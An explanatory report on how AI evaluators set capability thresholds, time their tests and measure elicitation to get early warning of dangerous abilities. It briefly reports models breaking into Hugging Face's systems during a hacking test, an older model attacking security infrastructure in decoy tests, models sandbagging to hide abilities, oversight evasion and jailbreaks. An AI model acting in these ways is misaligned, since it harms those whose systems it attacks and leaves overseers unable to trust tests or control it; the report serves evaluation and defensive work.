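# How early AI evaluators can warn of dangerous capabilities: weapons development, cyberattack, autonomy, deception and persuasion

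## What counts as an early warning about an AI model

AI companies, government bodies and independent organisations test advanced AI models for abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a weapon or breaking into computer networks. A test gives early warning when its result reaches somebody who can still act on it. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, and it paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules. It released the model 27 days later, after strengthening the safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

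### The basic terms

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could enable severe harm. Astra's dangerous capability was finding previously unknown software flaws and turning them into working attacks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which gave the field much of its vocabulary, sets a high bar for severity, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

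An evaluator is whoever tests the model. For Astra, that was first of all OpenAI itself. An evaluator can also be a government body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or an independent organisation.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or government says stronger protections are needed. Some evaluators add a lower alert threshold, which a model should pass first. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. No single score settles whether a model has met a threshold like this. OpenAI's model Astra got 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into the model's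 training. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts direct the model against a hardened browser and operating system (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It based its final judgement on all of this evidence together.

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model's best performance, through tools, prompts, extra training and computing time. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute let a model made by Anthropic process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) on each attempt at a simulated attack. The model was still improving when it hit that limit, so its score is better read as a minimum for what it can do.

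Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it. Evaluators measure it by comparing a group that has the model with a group that doesn't. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), biology experts with GPT-4 and internet access scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy, on a ten-point scale, than experts with only internet access.

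A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The AI Security Institute estimates that one of its simulated attacks would take a person about 20 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Evaluators calculate a time horizon from many tasks of different lengths, so this result alone doesn't establish one. The measure is useful because evaluators can plot it over time and extend the trend, but the estimated trend has changed. In November 2025 the Institute estimated that cyber ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and The Decoder, in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, reported that two newer models had already exceeded that pace.

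### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a model can do if directed to, while propensity is what it tends to do of its own accord. One can rise as the other falls. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skill. OpenAI then built decoy tests from the hardest tasks in that evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the assigned problem. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did, despite being much better at hacking.

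Early warning depends mostly on capability, for reasons that Shevlane and colleagues set out. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A criminal who gets past a model's refusals can do harm with it even if the model has no bad tendencies. Good behaviour is also hard to establish, because it has to hold across settings that no evaluator can list in advance. A model that never misbehaves in one family of decoy tests may still misbehave elsewhere. Propensity matters more once a developer has found a dangerous capability and must decide what to do with the model. OpenAI released Astra without reducing its capabilities, relying on the model's behaviour, safeguards against misuse and limits on who could use its strongest functions.

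### The stages of a model's life

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies, known as checkpoints, along the way. At this stage, usually only the developer can receive a warning, and it has its widest choice of responses. It can stop the run, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model. It can also get some notice before training by testing weaker models and extrapolating, although some abilities appear only at larger scale.

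The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how its members, the large AI developers, look for early warnings. Some run cheap automated tests throughout training and examine a model more fully if its scores jump unusually. The automated tests take days, while closer tests of whether a model removes a specific obstacle to causing harm take from a few days to a couple of weeks. An early checkpoint may do badly simply because it is unfinished, and the Forum concedes that predicting a model's final abilities from early snapshots is hard.

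A result also applies only to the version of the model tested. When the AI Security Institute first tested Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated cyberattacks, the model failed the second. About a month later, a newer checkpoint completed the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

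Developers sometimes stop training. OpenAI paused part of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back one large run until 28 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited both the incident and the early Astra results as reasons for tightening its controls. But the two-week pause came after a break-in, so it is a weaker precedent for early warning than it first looks.

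Internal deployment comes next, when the developer's own staff use the model before, or without, any public release. Outsiders may not know that the model exists. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A warning at this stage lets the developer restrict the model to a few teams, isolate it or monitor it more closely.

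The usefulness of a warning just before release depends on the danger. An amateur who wants help with a weapon has to wait until the model is widely available, so a test shortly before release may be early enough for that risk. But a model that acts on its own or deceives its testers can do damage inside the company before release, and a capable spy service can steal it from there, so for those dangers the test comes too late. Developers' practices have begun to reflect this. OpenAI now requires an evaluation of a model's behaviour before staff may use it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed a release by six weeks and limited its employees' use of the model, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to what employees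 have.

The Astra warning also came at this stage. It was early relative to release, but the tests had probably found an ability that Astra already had. On 1 September OpenAI judged that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and apart from any further training, it was the same model that had prompted the warning in August.

A limited release, in which the developer gives the model only to chosen outsiders, can warn the people whose systems are at risk. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the model to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The flaws the model found include a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. OpenBSD's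 maintainers have since fixed it.

After a model's public release, anyone can discover abilities its evaluators missed, even months later, through new ways of prompting. If the model runs only on the company's computers, the company can still add restrictions or withdraw it, but withdrawal doesn't undo what people have already obtained from the model. In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic take its Claude Fable model offline because of a way to bypass its safeguards. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #173* that the shutdown had lasted seven days so far.

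The last stage is the arrival of similar open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. Nobody can recall such a model, and a user can train its refusals away. At that point, mostly defenders can still act, by repairing software or tightening control over dangerous materials. The useful warning for them is about the first closed model with the same ability, because they can learn from it roughly what is coming. In April, Anthropic said it expected abilities like those of Mythos to spread before long, possibly to developers with no commitment to safety.

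### Who receives the warning

Warning the developer is fastest, and the developer has the most control over the model, but it also loses money by heeding the warning. For this reason, most large developers separate the people who test models from the people who build them, and the Frontier Model Forum describes designated decision-makers with enough authority to halt a release or a training run.

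Unlike a developer, a government can compel other companies to act and can alert banks or power companies in confidence, but it first has to know about the danger. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government asks developers to voluntarily give it access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The standards are confidential, and CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, found that neither side has to publish the results or even say whether a company took part. A company could therefore warn the government without anyone else learning of it. Officials' powers to act on such a warning are also unsettled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested new legislation to let a federal body decide when a pause in training is warranted.

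A public warning reaches everyone who might protect themselves, along with legislators and rival developers. The AI Security Institute's report on Mythos is one example, and it ends by advising organisations to install security updates promptly, control access and keep good logs. But Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that a published result can also encourage weapons programmes by showing that something is possible. In biology especially, there is a reasonable case for telling a government much more than the public.

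A test result is a warning only if someone can act on it. If a testing team correctly finds a new ability but has no say over release, and its finding is filed away, the danger is the same as if the test had never been run. The same is true if a developer has the authority to act but learns what its open-weight model can do a month after publishing it, when it is too late to do anything.

A result can also be too ambiguous to persuade the people who receive it to act, so it matters how much proof they require. OpenAI acted on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, and confirmed that level 25 days later. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have lost nearly all the time the warning gained.

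### Where the practice came from

In May 2023, Shevlane and 20 co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research groups made the founding proposal. They listed nine kinds of dangerous capability and proposed testing for them before and during training and before and after release, with results going to people outside the company. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had already done a little of this, testing GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to spread and sustain themselves. Shevlane and colleagues did not expect the method to catch everything, and they warned that too much faith in test results could itself lead companies to release risky models.

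In a January 2024 study, OpenAI used the phrase "early warning system" for a test of biological risk, meant as a tripwire that would signal the need for caution and further testing. Fifty biology experts and fifty students worked on tasks covering the stages of making a biological threat, half of each group with GPT-4 and half without. The gains were small (for students, 0.25 points out of ten for accuracy) and not statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, replied that this may overstate what the study showed. The criticism has some merit, since by OpenAI's own account 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects. The study also did not settle how much uplift would count as dangerous, which evaluators need to know before they can use such a test as a tripwire.

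Google DeepMind built its first set of tests at about the same time. Phuong (2024), in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, described tests of hacking, persuasion, self-proliferation (a model keeping copies of itself running and paying for them) and reasoning about its own situation. DeepMind wanted its tests to trigger some time before an ability became critical. Phuong acknowledged that they could not yet do this well, because the tasks were too easy for success on them to justify drastic action and hardly anyone was working on how to estimate the time remaining. DeepMind had started measuring how much help a model needed to finish a task, hoping this would fall steadily enough to extrapolate. Scores on most of the tests had risen by about 20% in the two or three months between two Gemini models, and a few weeks of elicitation added roughly another 30%.

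Evaluators now work mainly on five categories of danger: biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; autonomous action, including automated AI research; deception; and persuasion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes all five in its definition of dangerous capabilities. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that such capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years without new safeguards. The main evaluators are the developers themselves, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart; and independent organisations such as METR, which focuses on autonomy, and SecureBio, which works on biology. They cover the five categories unevenly. The Frontier Model Forum's account of what developers typically assess focuses on weapons,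 cyberattack and autonomous AI research, adds deception for some companies, and omits persuasion.

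## How thresholds and testing intervals determine the time gained

An evaluator who looks only for the dangerous capability itself will usually find it after the model has it, as probably happened with Astra. To gain time, the evaluator has to set an alert threshold below the dangerous level and test often enough that no model goes from one to the other between rounds of testing. The gap between the two levels is the safety buffer. Of the three largest evaluators among developers, Google DeepMind bases its published rules most openly on this idea.

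### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. The levels cover weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and automated AI research, and they are defined in words rather than by scores. For example, a model reaches the cyberattack level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

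DeepMind carries out a full assessment before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company. The assessment centres on what DeepMind calls early warning evaluations, tests that use specific scenarios of harm to measure how near the model is to a critical level. Testers give the model tools and extra computing time to find out what other people could build with it.

Google DeepMind then checks the results against an alert threshold, which it sets "marginally earlier" than the critical level. The alert is meant to identify a model line that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so the right threshold depends on how fast models are improving and how long it is until that assessment. If progress speeds up and the buffer becomes too small, DeepMind may test more often or move the threshold. It can base an alert on expert judgement and other information as well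 as test scores.

When a model reaches the alert threshold, DeepMind's staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. Most plans will centre on tighter security for the model's parameters and stronger protections in products, so that both are in place for later models. If the company concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Raising it is sometimes a fair correction to a test that turned out to be too easy, but it can also reduce the warning time, because a higher threshold leaves a smaller buffer unless the critical level is further away than DeepMind had thought.

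DeepMind decides whether to repeat the full assessment each time it finishes a further round of training on a model, rather than on a fixed schedule. It looks at the new version's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and sometimes runs a light version of the early warning evaluations. It repeats the full assessment before a release only if the version has gained meaningful ability and the gain could undermine DeepMind's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. A small release to trusted testers can go ahead without a full assessment. DeepMind gives no figure for the size of any buffer, so outsiders can't calculate how much warning it expects to get.

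Since April 2026, Google DeepMind has also had Tracked Capability Levels, which mark capabilities that pose a risk of significant but not severe harm, whereas alert thresholds mark that a model is close to a critical level. A model that reaches a tracked level needs its own risk assessment and proportionate protections before release. Of the two tracked levels so far, one covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks for people with low to medium resources. The other, "stealth and situational awareness", covers a model that understands its own deployment and can get around basic oversight so well that DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

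In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research institute GovAI welcomes this earlier layer but objects that DeepMind never explains where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. For weapons, that distinction is the only difference between the tracked level and the critical one. The commentator also finds it unclear which tests would decide whether a model has reached the stealth level. Both objections bear on timing. If nobody knows the distance between two levels, a model's reaching the lower one doesn't show how long remains before it reaches the upper one.

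### OpenAI's tiers and Anthropic's older rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger the company tracks most closely. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole production cycle itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires security controls while it develops a High model and safeguards before it releases one. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In 2025 the company committed to halting further development at that level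 until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI has no separate alert threshold, so its alarm is set at the capability threshold itself. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. When a model reaches one of these scores, OpenAI's safety advisers can ask for slower work by human experts. OpenAI ties most of its tests to releases. It tests every frontier model it plans to release, internal agents that are a substantial advance, and updates with unexpectedly large gains. It can also test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts point to a severe risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, requires a review before release in addition to the one before staff use, which gives the company another chance to notice a new ability.

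In practice, OpenAI's advance notice of a Critical capability comes mostly from the High tier beneath it. In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though its new models could pose High risk (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). It deployed the first model that it treated as High for cyberattack in February 2026, and about six months later, on 6 August, it decided that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra. This six-month gap is a rough estimate from a single case, since OpenAI may have treated the earlier model as High partly as a precaution, and Astra may have had the ability before anyone tested for it.

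Six months was also too short for OpenAI to finish its own rules. In 2025, the company expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework and that Astra was already close to the Critical level.

Anthropic formerly required a full round of tests once a model became "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested, under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect that May. A model met this standard if it had either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation. Effective compute expresses a model's performance as the amount of training computation an older model would have needed to match it,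 so it includes gains from better algorithms. Anthropic counted the elicitation improvements in months because it had no way to measure their effect. Ideally, it would finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month. The testers also had to make an informal forecast of how much the results would improve before the next round.

Parts of Anthropic's policy had the same purpose as an alert threshold, though it didn't use that term. Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. If a model was only just below, the executive in charge of the policy could allow less than the usual fourfold growth until stronger protections were ready. For automated AI research, Anthropic would begin testing for the full threshold once a model reached a lower checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software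 tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

### Calculating the lead time

Suppose ability doubles every D months. Let a be the alert threshold and c the capability threshold, both measured on the same scale. Going from a to c takes log₂(c/a) doublings, or D × log₂(c/a) months, which is the most warning this alert threshold can give.

Testing and reporting then use up part of the time. Suppose evaluators run a full set of tests every T months. The worst case is a model that passes the alert threshold just after a round of tests, because nobody will look again for another T months. After that it takes R months to analyse the result and get it to someone who can act. The worst-case lead time is

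L = D × log₂(c/a) − T − R

If testing rounds are a time T apart, evaluators lose T/2 of warning time on average when a model passes the alert threshold at a random moment, and almost none when it passes just before a round.

In a hypothetical example, the capability threshold is four times the alert threshold, so the buffer is two doublings. Evaluators test every six months and take one month to report, so a warning can come up to seven months after a model crosses the alert threshold. If ability doubles every eight months, the model takes 16 months to cross the buffer, and the worst-case warning is nine months. If ability doubles every four months, the model crosses in eight months, and the worst-case warning is one month. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, the worst-case warning is zero, and at three months it comes one month too late.

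Testing more often cannot easily make up for faster progress. With this buffer of two doublings, each month cut from the doubling time shortens the warning by two months, while each month cut from the test interval adds back only one. At a doubling time of four months, even continuous testing would give only seven months of warning. To get back to nine months while testing every six months, evaluators would need a buffer of four doublings, which means setting the alert threshold at one-sixteenth of the capability threshold instead of a quarter. An alert that low would go off for models that are far from dangerous, and the developer would have good reason to want it raised again.

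Quicker reporting can gain at most the original value of R. A developer that always reported after a few days of tests, as OpenAI did with Astra, would gain a little under a month compared with the example.

Anthropic's older rule dealt with part of the problem by measuring the test interval in ability instead of months. If a test is due after every s doublings, then tests come faster when progress does, and the worst case becomes

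L = D × (log₂(c/a) − s) − R

If the buffer is larger than the step between tests, some time remains after the test at any speed of progress, and only slow reporting can make the warning late. Anthropic's step was a fourfold increase in effective compute. With a buffer of the same size, no time would be left, so Anthropic needed its provision for allowing less growth when a model was just below a threshold. The six-month limit for elicitation had the weakness of any calendar interval, because people can find better ways to use a model before the next test. DeepMind's checks for material gains could work like the effective-compute rule if the general benchmarks they partly rely on reflect changes in the dangerous abilities.

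A positive L means only that the warning comes before the danger. The people who receive it still have to finish responding within L. The 27 days between OpenAI's announcement about Astra and Astra's release would take up nearly all of the one-month warning in the example.

### What imperfect tests cost

The formula assumes that tests never miss an AI system above the alert threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) works out what happens if they sometimes miss one. Its model puts danger on a single scale, y, and describes a set of tests by its sensitivity, r(y), which is the rate at which the tests show that a system has reached level y, ignoring any results for higher levels. Sensitivity is high at levels where evaluators have many good tests and zero where they have none.

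The evaluator's estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test comes back positive. Tests for levels above the system's true level, Y, always come back negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. To find the chance that it gets no higher than some ŷ, divide the stretch of the scale between ŷ and Y into thin slices. The tests in a slice of width du miss with probability 1 − r(u)du, and the estimate stays at or below ŷ only if the tests in every slice miss. Multiplying all these probabilities together gives

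F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to Y.

The probability of detecting that a system has passed a level is 1 minus F at that level. It is zero until the system reaches the level, then rises as the system moves further past it, because the system can pass more of the tests. The estimator's bias is the average gap between ŷ and the true level. If sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate soon settles at an average of 1/k below the true level. An evaluator who reports the highest level found will therefore underestimate the danger on average, even if every individual result is correct. OpenAI makes a similar allowance, without a number, when it treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

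If y is measured in doublings of ability and k is 2 per doubling, again an illustrative value, the tests have a 63% chance of having detected the crossing when a model is half a doubling past the alert threshold, and an 86% chance at one full doubling. On average, the model gets 1/k of a doubling past the threshold before the tests detect the crossing, a lag of D/k months. The last column below is the worst-case lead time minus this lag.

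| Doubling time | Time to cross the buffer | Worst-case warning, perfect tests | Worst-case warning less mean detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 1 month | −1 month |
| 3 months | 6 months | −1 month | −2.5 months |

*Illustrative values: c/a = 4, T = 6 months, R = 1 month, k = 2 per doubling.*

The break-even doubling time rises from 3.5 months to about 4.7.

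The last column assumes that the model first becomes detectable just after a round of tests. In a slightly better case, the model passes the alert threshold itself just after a round, then improves for six months before the next one, which makes it easier to detect. With a doubling time of eight months, that next round has a 78% chance of detecting the model, leaving nine months of warning. If it misses, the following round will probably detect the model with three months left. With a doubling time of four months, the chance is 95%, but detection leaves only one month of warning, and after a miss the next report comes five months too late. The averages in the table don't show this variation in warning time.

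Weak tests can cancel out a buffer. If k were 0.5 instead of 2, the mean lag would be two doublings, equal to the whole buffer in the example. Even with continuous testing, a model would have a 37% chance of reaching the capability threshold without setting off the alert.

### Where to put the tests

Bova and colleagues used the model to compare ways of spreading tests across levels of severity. They set the threshold of concern at 5 on a danger scale from 0 to 10 and assumed that AI systems advance one unit per time step. They compared two sets of tests that both covered the scale evenly, one four times as sensitive as the other. The more sensitive set detected the crossing after 0.5 steps on average, and the less sensitive set after 1.5. The less sensitive set still eventually caught more than 90% of crossings because it had some coverage at every level.

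Bova and colleagues then cut sensitivity almost to zero above level 6, to simulate a lack of funding for tests of more severe dangers. The stronger tests now missed the crossing entirely about 10% of the time, and the weaker ones 40%. The weaker tests' average lag fell to 1.27 steps, but only because the average leaves out crossings they never detected. An evaluator's record of how quickly it found past dangers can mislead in the same way. With the threshold moved above level 6, both sets of tests missed more than 80% of crossings.

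With strong tests only at the top of the scale, above level 6, evaluators would probably still detect the crossing, but about one step later than with even coverage. They would also see little of the rise towards the threshold beforehand, and would have less reason to prepare for the crossing.

The paper also considers evaluators who build up their tests over time on a limited budget. If they spend it all on dangers close to what current systems can do, their estimates fall further and further behind, because they choose each new test using earlier estimates that were already too low. If they spend it all on a distant threshold, they can't see the trend towards it, and may take the lack of evidence to mean they have plenty of time. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between the two. Starting late makes the work harder, since evaluators then have to build more tests in less time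 and know less about what to test for.

A developer with an alert threshold needs tests that cover the whole safety buffer, because in this model the chance of noticing that a system has passed the alert threshold depends entirely on tests at levels above it. If the developer has only one test at the alert threshold and another at the capability threshold, there is no test in between to catch a system that the first one missed.

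Bova and colleagues chose the sensitivities in their model for illustration. They looked at real tests by METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, but concluded that sensitivity was hard to infer from the published results and left a method for doing so to later work. The model is therefore better for comparing testing plans than for predicting how much warning any of them will give.

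### Where the assumptions fail

A single scale can't fully capture how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack has two alternative conditions, and a model could meet one while remaining far from the other. Making a weapon takes several skills, and the Frontier Model Forum describes tests for whichever one experts consider the bottleneck. A model might improve at every other skill for a year without becoming much more dangerous, then become far more dangerous once it learns that one. Bova and colleagues expect the greatest risks from systems that combine abilities, such as long-term planning and scheming, but their model doesn't cover combinations. Evaluators can partly address this by working out a lead time for each route to harm and preparing for the shortest, but only for routes they have thought of.

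Some capability thresholds for automated AI research depend on effects that have already happened. A model reaches Google DeepMind's first critical level in this area if it "has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. One of OpenAI's two criteria for Critical self-improvement is that a new generation of model can be produced five times as fast as in 2024, at a pace sustainable for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading indicator, a superhuman research agent. By the time anyone can confirm a lagging indicator, the model has already crossed the threshold, so any warning has to come from a lower alert threshold or a different sign.

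The assumption of smooth growth is also doubtful, because ability often jumps with each new model. In the example with a doubling time of three months, models improve by two doublings between six-monthly tests, which is the entire buffer. Evaluators could find one model just below the alert threshold and the next already at the capability threshold. An unusually large jump could have the same effect even when average progress is slower. Bova and colleagues also consider an S-shaped pattern, in which danger rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. Evaluators who extrapolate from the slow early part will expect the steep part too late, even if their estimates have been accurate up to then. Testing more checkpoints during training would help if the ability develops gradually over the run. The Frontier Model Forum says that when developers should test depends partly on planned increases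 in model size and on whether they could reverse a release.

The assumption of constant sensitivity also fails if models sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A more capable model may be better at recognising a test and hiding what it can do, so sensitivity could fall as the danger rises. The estimate might then level off while the true level kept climbing, and evaluators could not tell this from a real slowdown using the results alone. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI plans either to find elicitation methods that overcome the sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound on how the model would have scored without it. The second option adds a margin to the score, which has the same effect as lowering the alert threshold and causes the same extra false alarms.

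The model also omits false alarms, which can delay the response to genuine warnings. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning as one barrier, where people working to a tight deadline dismiss an early warning as a false positive, then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. The detection lag is then short, but R keeps growing until someone with authority accepts the result. A wide buffer makes such dismissals more likely because more of its alerts will concern models that are still far from dangerous. Anthropic's former rule reduced this problem by treating a model as over the threshold unless testers could show otherwise, so nobody had to convince others that a warning was genuine before protections took effect.

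## Why a test can miss what a model can do

A test can understate a model's abilities even when the model has no reason to hide them. If the model completes a task without cheating or having seen the answer, it has shown that it can do the task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have stopped it too early, given it poor tools or tried too few times. A test result is therefore a lower bound on ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between that result and the best result anyone could get from the same model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about a test set-up unless it describes how the testers elicited those abilities.

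### Too little computing time

A model uses tokens at every step of a long task, and the evaluator has to limit how many it can use. Until recently the limit made little difference, because models lost track of what they were doing and got stuck early. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, an AI security company, found that this changed with models from about November 2025. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation tested models on some of its private hacking tasks with much higher limits than usual, which were 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI also let the models compress the record of their earlier work to help them keep track of it. Success rates kept rising as the limits rose, and newer models gained more than older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million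 tokens to 50 million.

Each doubling of the limit raised AISI's success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last. Even so, a single attempt at the 50-million limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, which an ordinary criminal could afford. The study covered only hacking, and its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to establish the true success rates.

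AISI researchers then looked at other subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five public benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. In half of the attempts, the model received a score for each answer. The benefit from the extra tokens varied widely.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain |
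|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

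*Percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own scale. The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 tasks.*

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because the usual limits were already generous, but on HealthBench the models stopped improving early. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help most where a model can search, use tools and check its own work, for example by running code to see if it fails. If so, tests of hacking are especially likely to underestimate a model. Tests of medical or biological knowledge may be less likely to, though the study included no test of weapons-related biology.

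A low token limit reduces success most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* examined 78 AISI hacking tasks and 211 METR software tasks, and found that the fewest tokens any model needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. On AISI's simulated network attack, which would take a person about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens.

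### How a token limit can hide a crossed threshold

AISI also estimated time horizons on its hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 4 hours with a limit of 50 million. If a developer had set its alert threshold at 2 hours and its capability threshold at 8 hours, the model's horizon would have to triple to set off the alert when tested with the smaller limit, but with the larger limit it would already be at twice the alert threshold and one doubling short of the capability threshold.

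The error can use up the whole safety buffer. AISI found that the larger limit raised the strongest models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. With the small limit, such a model would only just set off the developer's alert, and the developer would think it had two doublings left before the capability threshold, or eight months if ability doubles every four. But the model would already be 0.8 of a doubling past the threshold, so the warning would come about three months late, plus any delay in testing or reporting.

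A developer could define both thresholds at a fixed token limit, which would make its results consistent. To set that limit, it would have to estimate how much a real attacker would spend, then revise the limit as tokens got cheaper.

The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve, since newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and 67 to 91 days at the lower. A buffer of two doublings would last about three months at the faster rate, but an evaluator testing at the lower limit would expect it to last four and a half to six months. Both rates are uncertain because the trend is based on few models, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10–30% of tasks.

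### Tools, refusals and the number of attempts

A model that fails when it has to answer in a single message may succeed with a command line, internet access and a scaffold, a program that lets it plan, act and correct itself. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times would have. Anthropic's former rule called for new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute. If testers use these techniques poorly or not at all, they could therefore miss more progress than the rule allowed between two rounds of testing.

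AISI's protocol is a checklist for its own researchers. They choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and try to keep test data out of the material they use for tuning. They check for major failures and for whether the model is using its tools properly, then work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also record what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it. AISI says that elicitation is partly a craft and that methods often transfer poorly between models, so testers have to redo some of the work for each new one. How far they should go depends on the attacker they are considering. A lone amateur is unlikely to build a system in which several copies of a model criticise one another, but a well-funded group might.

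A model may also score low on a weapons test because its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests, even if it is able to answer them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers therefore keep versions for testing that rarely refuse, and sometimes train them further in the dangerous subject. Even people with few resources can often get past refusals with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) or a little extra training. An evaluator who has only the public version can't tell what the model would have done if it hadn't refused.

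Rare successes are easy to miss by chance, and one success is enough for an attacker who can easily keep trying. METR makes six attempts at each task in its time-horizon tests. If a model had a 5% chance of success on each attempt, all six would fail 74% of the time (0.95⁶). An evaluator would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the model succeed at least once.

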